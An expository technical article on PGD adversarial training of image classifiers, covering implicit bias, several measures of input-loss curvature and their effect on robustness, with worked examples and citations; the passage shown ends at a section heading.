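# The implicit bias of PGD adversarial training and the curvature of the loss around inputs

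## What are PGD adversarial training, implicit bias and input curvature?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Ordinary neural networks have almost no defence against this. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports a network that correctly labels 94.9% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the same network labels 0.0% correctly.

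Adversarial training is the most common remedy. The network learns from attacked images instead of the originals, and the best-known version produces the attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD). Many different networks can fit the attacked images equally well, and the method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others. This bias can affect how strongly the loss curves around each image. That curvature affects how much a small change to the image can raise the loss and how easily a gradient-based attack can find that change.

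### The min-max objective and the PGD update

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unperturbed images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise the worst loss near each image instead:

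$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is its budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the allowed perturbations form a box around the image. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

For a deep network the inner maximum is out of reach in practice, and attacks only approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

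$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$$

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is the exact answer when the loss is linear in the image. Each pixel then contributes to the loss independently of the others, so the attacker does best by pushing every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss curves inside the box, the gradient at the centre can point to the wrong corner.

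PGD deals with the bend by taking several smaller steps and computing a new gradient at each. The training loop, following the pseudocode that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give, does this for each image:

1. Start from a random $\delta$, with every entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Repeat $K$ times: compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$ with respect to the pixels, add $\alpha$ times its sign to $\delta$, and clip every entry of $\delta$ back into $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.
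3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$.

The clipping is the "projection" in the name. If a pixel's perturbation is $+7/255$ and the step adds $2/255$, clipping reduces the total to the limit of $8/255$. In practice, the weight update averages over a small batch of images.

On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size $2/255$. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a ten-step attack at the same budget. At a step size of $2/255$, eight steps are enough to move a pixel from one side of the box to the other, a distance of $16/255$. Wong and colleagues note that $K$ steps make training roughly $K$ times slower than standard training.

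Step 3 treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the attack depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the weight gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. They concede that the theorem's assumptions fail here, since PGD finds only approximate maximisers and common networks are not smooth. Their evidence that treating $\delta$ as a constant still works is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments. Training therefore protects a network against the perturbations that the attack finds, and only indirectly against the other perturbations in the box.

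Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a given attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the two should be reported together. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, all at the same perturbation budget. Since a stronger attack may exist, robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

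### Implicit bias and explicit penalties

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, so that every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount because the two partial derivatives are equal. Starting from $(0,0)$, it ends at $(1,1)$, which is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Starting from $(1,-1)$, it ends at $(2,0)$, which has the same loss.

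*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the general results. In linear regression, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. In logistic regression on two classes that a straight line or plane can separate, it approaches the separator with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training point. Results for realistic deep networks are much weaker.

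An explicit penalty changes the loss, whereas implicit bias determines which of the loss's minima training reaches. Adding $0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss above moves the minimum to about $(0.95, 0.95)$ regardless of the starting point, and this solution no longer fits the data exactly.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) extended the study of implicit bias to adversarial training, using linear classifiers to avoid the complications of deep networks. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) defines implicit bias as the optimiser's selection among solutions compatible with minimising the training objective. For PGD adversarial training, that objective is the min-max loss, so strictly the comparison should be between networks with the same adversarial training loss.

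A PGD-trained network may be flatter than a standard-trained one for two reasons, and much of the work on curvature does not separate them. The first is the objective. A loss that stays low across the whole box can curve only slightly at that scale, so the objective alone excludes many strongly curved networks. The second is the optimiser, which determines which of the remaining networks training reaches. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, for example, describe PGD training as a regulariser on curvature, which does not distinguish between the two.

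Optimiser settings can also affect input curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent with a larger constant learning rate settles at solutions with lower input curvature, even though the loss has no curvature term. The paper states that this argument does not cover early training, highly unstable runs or adaptive optimisers.

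### Five measures of input curvature

The input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases with the weights held fixed. Input curvature is how fast this gradient changes as the image changes. The input Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives $\partial^2 \ell / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, describes it fully. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $H$ has more than nine million entries. Researchers reduce it to a single number in several ways, which may disagree.

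Take an "image" with only two pixels, $u$ and $v$, sitting at the origin, with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the loss

$$\ell(u,v) = 1 + 3u + 4v + 4u^2 - 3v^2$$

The input gradient at the origin is $(3,4)$, with length 5. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 8 and $-6$, so the loss bends upwards along $u$ and downwards along $v$. Both entries of the gradient stay positive throughout the box, so FGSM and a PGD attack with enough steps both end at the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$.

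The largest eigenvalue of $H$ measures the strongest upward bend in any direction, which here is 8. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues average it over 100 training images. The largest eigenvalue would still be 8 if the downward bend were $-60$ instead of $-6$, but the spectral norm, which is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, would rise from 8 to 60.

The second derivative along the attack direction measures curvature only in that direction. For the unit vector $s = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, it is $s^\top H s = (8-6)/2 = 1$, which is small because the upward and downward curvature nearly cancel along the diagonal.

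A finite-difference gradient change compares the gradient at two points. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at the end of the full FGSM step. In the example, the gradient goes from $(3,4)$ to $(3.8, 3.4)$, a change of length 1 over a distance of about 0.14, or roughly 7 per unit of distance. They call this quantity the second directional derivative, but their formula uses the change in the whole gradient vector, including the part perpendicular to the step. The second derivative along the step excludes that part and is only 1.

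Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure gradient changes over a finite distance because many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The outputs of such a network, before the loss function, are piecewise linear in the image, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere and their slope changes only at the kinks between the pieces. Measuring over a finite distance picks up the kinks that an attack would cross.

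Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object to all raw Hessian norms. Robust networks have small input gradients, and scaling a function down shrinks its gradient and Hessian together, so a small Hessian doesn't necessarily mean that the network is closer to linear. They instead divide the spectral norm of $H$ by the sum of the gradient's length and a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, this normalised curvature is $8/5 = 1.6$.

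The last measure does without second derivatives. The local linearity error of Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, is the largest gap inside the box between the actual loss and its first-order prediction:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \big|$$

For the two-pixel loss, the maximum gap is 0.04, at $(\pm 0.1, 0)$. The gap is only 0.01 at the corner where the attack ends. On a real network, Qin and colleagues search for the maximum with 50 PGD steps, and this search can underestimate it.

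The next table gives all five measures for this loss and for three small changes to it: replacing $-3v^2$ with $+3v^2$, dividing the whole loss by ten, and doubling the budget.

| Measure at the origin | Original | $+3v^2$ | Loss ÷ 10 | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Second derivative along the attack | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient change over the FGSM step | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
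| Normalised curvature | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Local linearity error | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.16 |

Changing one sign multiplies the second derivative along the attack by seven and nearly doubles the linearity error, but leaves the other measures unchanged. Dividing the loss by ten makes it look ten times flatter on every measure except the normalised one.

Two measures of curvature can move in opposite directions. For a linear classifier with logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,w^\top x$ is large when the classifier is confident and correct, the spectral norm of the Hessian is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\|w\|^2$, with $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The normalised curvature is $\sigma(m)\,\|w\|$. As $m$ rises from 0 to 5, the Hessian norm falls by a factor of about 38, while the normalised curvature nearly doubles. So as a network grows more confident on its training images, its loss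 can look flatter by one measure and more curved by the other.

### Curvature in the input and sharpness in the weights

The loss also has a Hessian with respect to the weights, and that Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the weight sharpness. Feng and Paudice explain that in adversarial training, researchers compute it with the adversarial examples held fixed, because tracking how the attack changes with the weights would take too much computation.

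Input curvature and weight sharpness are different quantities, even in a model with one weight. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the second derivative is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. With $w = 10$, $x = 0.1$ and $y = 1$, the fit is perfect, the input curvature is 100 and the weight sharpness is 0.01. Whether the two rise and fall together in trained networks is an empirical question. In the literature on generalisation, "flat" and "sharp" usually refer to the weights.

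### High compared with what?

An input curvature of 8 is high or low only in comparison with another network's curvature, computed with the same measure, the same image units and, for measures that use one, the same perturbation budget. The value depends on the scale of the loss and the units of the image. Some papers record pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, and switching from the first scale to the second divides every entry of the input Hessian by $255^2$, about 65,000.

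The most common baseline is standard training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it when they compare a network before and after extra training on adversarial examples. This baseline is easy to beat because standard training does nothing to keep the loss flat within the perturbation budget.

Networks trained with an explicit penalty on curvature are a stricter baseline for PGD-trained networks. Qin and colleagues add the local linearity error to the training loss, and Huang and colleagues add the gradient change along the FGSM step. If such a network reaches similar robust accuracy with less curvature, then the PGD-trained network has more curvature than that level of robustness requires.

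The remaining baseline is the same network earlier in training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use this baseline when they record the largest eigenvalue throughout a run. The architecture, data and units stay fixed, and only time varies. A PGD-trained network can have much lower curvature than its standard-trained counterpart and still have higher curvature at its thirtieth pass through the data than at its third.

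## How do slope and curvature enter the adversarial loss?

A Taylor expansion gives a simple picture of what adversarial training rewards and punishes. Write $g$ for the input gradient at the image $x$ and $H$ for the input Hessian. To second order, the loss at a perturbed image is

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $g^\top\delta$ is the change in loss due to the slope, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ is the correction for curvature. The adversarial loss is therefore the loss on the clean image plus the most that the attack can add through the two terms together. Doubling the perturbation doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more at larger perturbation budgets.

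### The slope term as a gradient penalty

Suppose first that the loss is straight, so that $H = 0$. The attack then has to maximise $g^\top\delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, with each $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. FGSM solves this exactly: it sets $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and each pixel value contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$. Adding these up gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

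In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the gradient was $(3,4)$ and the budget was 0.1, so the slope term is $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$. The loss rises by 0.71 at the corner where the attack ends, and the remaining 0.01 comes from the Hessian.

To first order, adversarial training minimises $\ell(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the standard loss plus a gradient penalty, a term that grows with the size of the input gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version, in which the norm that limits the attack determines the norm in the penalty. For example, a limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ gives the penalty $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from attacked ones, the weight of the penalty drops to $\epsilon/2$.

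Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up over all the pixels. Suppose every entry of the loss gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. With 3,072 entries and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attack raises the loss by about 0.96. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically changing the loss by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of a single design on CIFAR-10, using an explicit gradient penalty, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable regardless of the method, and the methods offered nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This is good evidence that the slope term dominates at the budget they tested, which was only 0.5% of the pixel range,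 or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255. They also found that gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, so the penalty's effect does not necessarily carry over to new images.

A gradient penalty can also miss a vulnerability entirely. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri et al., 2020) gives an example from linear regression, where the squared loss is quadratic and so its second-order expansion is exact. The model has many inputs, but only one of them is ever nonzero in the data. Gradient descent fits the data perfectly using that input and leaves the weights on the others at their random starting values. Suppose 100 unused inputs have weights of size 0.1, and an attacker changes each of those inputs by 0.1 in the worst direction. The prediction moves by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ and the loss rises from 0 to ½. The input gradient is zero at every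 data point because the prediction error there is zero, so the entire increase comes from the Hessian term.

### A loss with one pixel

With a single pixel, the attack can be worked out completely. Let the loss change by

$$g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2, \qquad |\delta| \le 1$$

where $g$ and $h$ are now plain numbers, and take $g = 1$.

If $h = 0$, the change is $\delta$, and its maximum is 1, at $\delta = 1$. If $h = 4$, the change is $\delta + 2\delta^2$, and its maximum is 3, also at $\delta = 1$, so upward curvature has tripled the maximum change.

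If $h = -4$, the change in loss is $\delta - 2\delta^2$, whose slope is $1 - 4\delta$. The slope reaches zero at $\delta = 1/4$, where the loss has risen by $1/4 - 2/16 = 1/8$, and the loss falls beyond that point. Because the slope is positive at the start, an FGSM attack takes one full step to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 1 lower than at the original input. An attack with steps of size 1/4 reaches the maximum after one step and stays there because the slope is zero.

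The table adds a steeper, more sharply bent loss.

| Slope $g$ | Curvature $h$ | Exact maximum | One full step | Four steps of ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −4 | 1/8 | −1 | 1/8 |
| 8 | −20 | 1.6 | −2 | 1.5 |

At a fixed slope, training against an exact attack penalises upward curvature and rewards downward curvature, so it does not simply favour flat losses. For $g = 1$, the exact maximum is $1 + h/2$ when $h \ge -1$ and $1/(2|h|)$ when $h < -1$. This maximum keeps shrinking as the loss bends further down, but never reaches zero.

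With a coarse attack, a network can instead lower the training loss by bending the surface. The one-step loss is $g + h/2$ for any positive slope, so making $h$ more negative lowers it without limit, whether or not the true maximum falls. In the last row of the table, the true maximum is 1.6, which is worse than the 1 of the straight loss, but a single full step gives $-2$, which looks much better. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe this as a degenerate minimum of single-step training. A flexible enough network can make the single-step loss small by being robust throughout the box, or by making the linear approximation so poor that the attack fails. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses while the training attack still fails. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022)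 also attributes this to high curvature, which means that the full step is no longer the most damaging one.

Smaller steps narrow this loophole but don't close it. If $g = 40$ and $h = -400$, the loss rises by 2 at $\delta = 0.1$ and is back at its starting value by $\delta = 0.2$. Steps of 1/4 jump over the peak, reverse, and alternate between 0 and 1/4, so PGD never reaches a point where the loss is higher than at the start. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claims that multi-step adversarial training still suffers from the degenerate minimum. This example is consistent with that claim, but how often it happens in practice depends on how sharply the loss of trained networks curves within a single step.

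The quadratic also suggests how long a step should be. Take a short trial step of length $\alpha_0$ and let $v$ be the slope at its end divided by the slope at its start. If the loss is quadratic and bends downward, the slope reaches zero at a distance of $\alpha_0/(1-v)$ from the start. For $h = -4$ and a trial step of 1/8, the slope falls from 1 to ½, so $v = ½$ and the formula gives 1/4, the exact location of the peak. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to set the length of its single-step attack. Single-step training already computes both gradients. *SORA* averages $v$ over successive batches and draws step lengths at random up to the resulting limit, so it adapts to the typical curvature of the loss but does not find the peak for each image.

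### From the loss to the distance

The same quadratic can answer a second question: how far must an attacker move an image before the network misclassifies it? Let $c$ be the rise in loss at which the label changes, and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, assumed positive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that, if the quadratic approximation holds, the smallest successful perturbation has a Euclidean length of at least

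$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 1$, this distance approaches 1 as $\nu$ goes to zero and is ½ when $\nu = 4$. For a fixed slope, more upward curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer. Negative eigenvalues do not appear in the bound, so downward curvature does not increase it.

The weak point of this result is its assumption that one quadratic describes the loss all the way to the adversarial example. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) avoid this assumption in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* by using the largest Hessian norm anywhere in a ball around the image to bound the margin, the difference between the scores of two classes. The bound holds without any approximation, but only for networks whose scores have continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. Searching the whole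 ball also takes too much computation for training, so their training method uses the Hessian at the image and again assumes that the function is roughly quadratic nearby.

### The Hessian of a ReLU network

For a ReLU network there is an exact formula for $H$ at almost every image. Within one linear piece of the network, or region, write the raw class scores as $z = Jx + b$, where row $i$ of the matrix $J$ is the gradient of the score of class $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. The Hessian follows in three steps:

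1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere.
2. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $g = J^\top(p - e_y)$.
3. Inside the region $J$ is constant, so only $p$ changes as the image moves. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the scores is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Hence

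$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived this formula in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) to study which pixels influence a prediction. The pointwise curvature depends only on the network's sensitivity $J$ and its confidence $p$, not on the correct label.

This Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Move the image in some direction $s$, and let $a = Js$ be the rates at which the class scores change. The curvature in that direction is

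$$s^\top H s = \sum_i p_i a_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i a_i\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of the rates $a_i$ when class $i$ has probability $p_i$. A variance cannot be negative. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reaches the same conclusion through Gershgorin's circle theorem, which confines the eigenvalues of a matrix to intervals computed from its rows. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved that the loss of a ReLU network has no negative input curvature almost everywhere, and that the rank of the Hessian is limited by the number of classes. Raising all scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, which removes one more dimension. For CIFAR-10, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues can differ from zero.

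The formula simplifies with two classes. Let $w$ be the correct class's row of $J$ minus the other row, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. The gradient is then $-(1-p)\,w$ and the Hessian is $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, so the loss curves only along the gradient. Singla and colleagues prove that with many classes, once the network is very confident, the Hessian is close to rank one and its leading eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on CIFAR-10, using finite differences for the Hessian. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.43 for a standard-trained network and 0.90 after extra training on adversarial examples.

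As with the logistic classifier of the previous section, higher confidence shrinks the Hessian. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.0099 at 0.99. According to *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020), adversarial training makes networks less confident, and more so at larger budgets. In the two-class case, a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.8 multiplies the factor by about 16, so the length of $w$ would have to shrink by a factor of four to keep the curvature unchanged. If the Hessian is smaller after adversarial training, the measured change therefore reflects both lower sensitivity and a change in confidence that may have increased the Hessian.

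### Where downward curvature comes from

If no ReLU network has negative curvature inside a region, the case $h = -4$ seems impossible. It arises at the kinks between regions, where the slope jumps. Take a one-pixel network with two classes whose margin in favour of the correct class is

$$m(\delta) = -\delta + 3\max(0,\ \delta - \tfrac{1}{4})$$

and whose loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Up to $\delta = 1/4$ the margin falls, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.83. The ReLU unit then switches on, the margin climbs, and at $\delta = 1$ the loss is down to 0.25. A full FGSM step lands there, well below the starting value.

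The second derivative of this loss is positive on both sides of the kink, and is 0.25 at $\delta = 0$. But the slope falls from 0.50 at $\delta = 0$ to $-0.45$ at $\delta = 1$, so a finite difference over the step gives about $-0.95$. The kind of bending that defeats a single-step attack therefore can't be detected from the pointwise Hessian of a ReLU network alone. Networks with smooth activations have no kinks, but their pointwise Hessian can have negative eigenvalues because their scores have nonzero second derivatives.

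The kinks also explain much of why attacks need several steps. If there are two classes and the whole box of allowed perturbations lies within one linear region, the loss depends on the image only through the margin, which is linear. The step that lowers the margin most then also raises the loss most, so FGSM finds the exact maximum, however strongly the loss curves. With more classes, the maximum is still at a corner of the box, but the gradient at the centre may point to a different corner.

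*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a multi-step attack in which the image does not cross any important kinks. After $K$ steps of plain gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$, the part of the gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has grown by a factor of $(1 + \alpha\lambda)^K$. For ten steps of size 0.1, that factor is 2.6 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 357 for an eigenvalue of 8. A long attack therefore turns towards the directions in which the loss bends upwards most. On three networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the gradient and the perturbation grew roughly exponentially with the number of steps. However, the derivation leaves out the perturbation budget and covers the sign steps of PGD only through a rough rescaling. Holding the linear region fixed also excludes negative eigenvalues, so the theory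 does not cover attacks that fail because the loss bends down.

### Whether the expansion holds at the usual budget

Even without kinks, a quadratic approximation can be badly wrong away from the image. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5 in favour of the correct class, and an attack lowers the margin by 10 without leaving the linear region. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.0, but the second-order expansion at the original image predicts only 0.41, because a confident network's loss has almost no slope or curvature there. Ma and colleagues identify this as a danger for training penalties built on the expansion, so they compute the Hessian of their own penalty at a partly attacked image.

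The existing guarantees apply to small perturbations. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) bounds the error of the first-order expansion for functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate, a condition that the kinks of a ReLU network violate. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tests a training penalty based on a local expansion of a ReLU network. At small budgets, this penalty matches PGD training with either 3 or 40 steps. According to the paper, larger budgets increasingly allow the attack to leave the region that the expansion describes.

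The expansion's accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$ differs from one network to another, and it can change during training as the network's slope, confidence and kinks change. The local linearity error directly measures how far the loss departs from its first-order approximation.

### Different curvature at the same loss

The expansion also does not determine which solution training reaches. In the one-pixel model, the exact maximum is 1 for $g = 1$ and $h = 0$, for $g = 0$ and $h = 2$, and for $g = 2$ and $h = -2$. The loss is linear in the first case, curves up in the second and curves down in the third. If these three networks have the same loss on the clean image, the min-max objective is equal for all three, so any tendency of training to reach one rather than another is implicit bias.

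A small calculation shows how such a preference can arise. A network starts at $g = 1$ and $h = 0$ and is trained with very small gradient steps against a full-step attack, so the measured change in loss is $g + h/2$. If $g$ and $h$ are themselves the weights, then when the measured change reaches zero, $g$ is 0.2, $h$ is $-0.4$, and the true maximum is 0.05. If the second weight is instead $\theta$, with $h = 10\,\theta$, the network can represent the same losses, but each update changes the curvature far more. When the measured change reaches zero, $g$ is 0.96 and $h$ is $-1.92$. The true maximum is then 0.24, almost five times as high.

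Both runs start from the same function, use the same attack and end at the same training loss. They differ only in how the weights control slope and curvature. In a deep network, that relationship involves millions of weights and changes during training. A Taylor expansion with respect to the image contains no information about it.

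## Do PGD-trained networks have high curvature around their inputs?

Only measurements on trained networks can show how much curvature training produces. Adversarially trained networks have far lower input curvature than networks with standard training. Whether their curvature is also lower than that of networks trained with an explicit penalty depends on the measure used. The one result suggesting that PGD-trained networks have high curvature rests largely on a worst-case bound over all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like the data.

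### Standard training as the baseline

In the best-known measurement, from 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 convolutional networks already trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then trained these networks further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Before and after this extra training, they estimated the input Hessian at 100 random test images, sorted its 3,072 eigenvalues for each image, and averaged the sorted lists.

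Only a few eigenvalues were large, and the extra training shrank them strongly on both datasets. The paper graphs these spectra but doesn't give the numerical values. It also plots the loss over a plane through a test image, with one axis perpendicular to the decision boundary and the other in a random direction. The original network's loss bends sharply in some directions, while the loss after adversarial training is smoother and closer to linear. The decision boundary also becomes flatter and moves farther from the image.

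This experiment does not quite measure PGD training, because it used the DeepFool attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and started from networks that had already undergone standard training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of adversarial examples from everything else that happens when a network trains from scratch.

Their attack results support the same conclusion without any Hessian estimate. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

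| Attack | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

If the loss were linear, an attacker would gain nothing from extra steps. Going from one step to twenty lowers the original network's accuracy by another 38 points, but lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4. After adversarial training, the gradient at the image predicts the loss across the rest of the box much better, even with the kinks in the loss. This also makes the more robust network easier to attack efficiently, since one step does nearly as well as twenty.

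### How much distance lower curvature buys

The previous section gave a lower bound on the length of the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$, assuming that the loss is quadratic. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Let $u$ be the unit eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue $\nu$, with $g$ the input gradient and $c$ the rise in loss that changes the label. Then

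$$\|r^*\| \le \frac{|g^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{(g^\top u)^2}} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side is the length of an attack that moves straight along $u$ until the loss has risen by $c$. This attack succeeds, so the smallest successful perturbation cannot be longer. The lower bound replaces $|g^\top u|$ with $\|g\|$, because the loss has no steeper slope than along the gradient and no greater upward curvature than along $u$. The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to $u$.

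For $\|g\| = 1$, $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4$, the lower bound is 0.50. The upper bound is 0.61 when the alignment between $g$ and $u$ is 0.43, the average for the standard-trained CIFAR-10 network. It is 0.52 when the alignment is 0.90, as it was after adversarial training, so the bounds then determine the distance to within about 3%.

The bounds fall as curvature rises, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this as support for the view that low curvature makes networks robust. But the slope matters too, and the two interact:

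| Slope $\|g\|$ | Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

Cutting the curvature to a tenth increases the distance by 70%, and cutting the slope to a tenth increases it by 37%. Cutting both quadruples the distance, because if only one is cut, the attacker can still use the other.

The network's confidence also affects robustness, through $c$. With two classes, the label changes when the loss reaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss starts at 0.01 and must rise by 0.68 to change the label. At a probability of 0.8, it must rise by only 0.47. Adversarial training changes slope, curvature and confidence together, so finding lower curvature alongside greater robustness does not show how much of the improvement came from the lower curvature.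 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues addressed this by training networks with a direct penalty on curvature, a method called CURE. On CIFAR-10, the resulting Hessian spectrum was very similar to that of the adversarially trained network.

### A gradient penalty as the baseline

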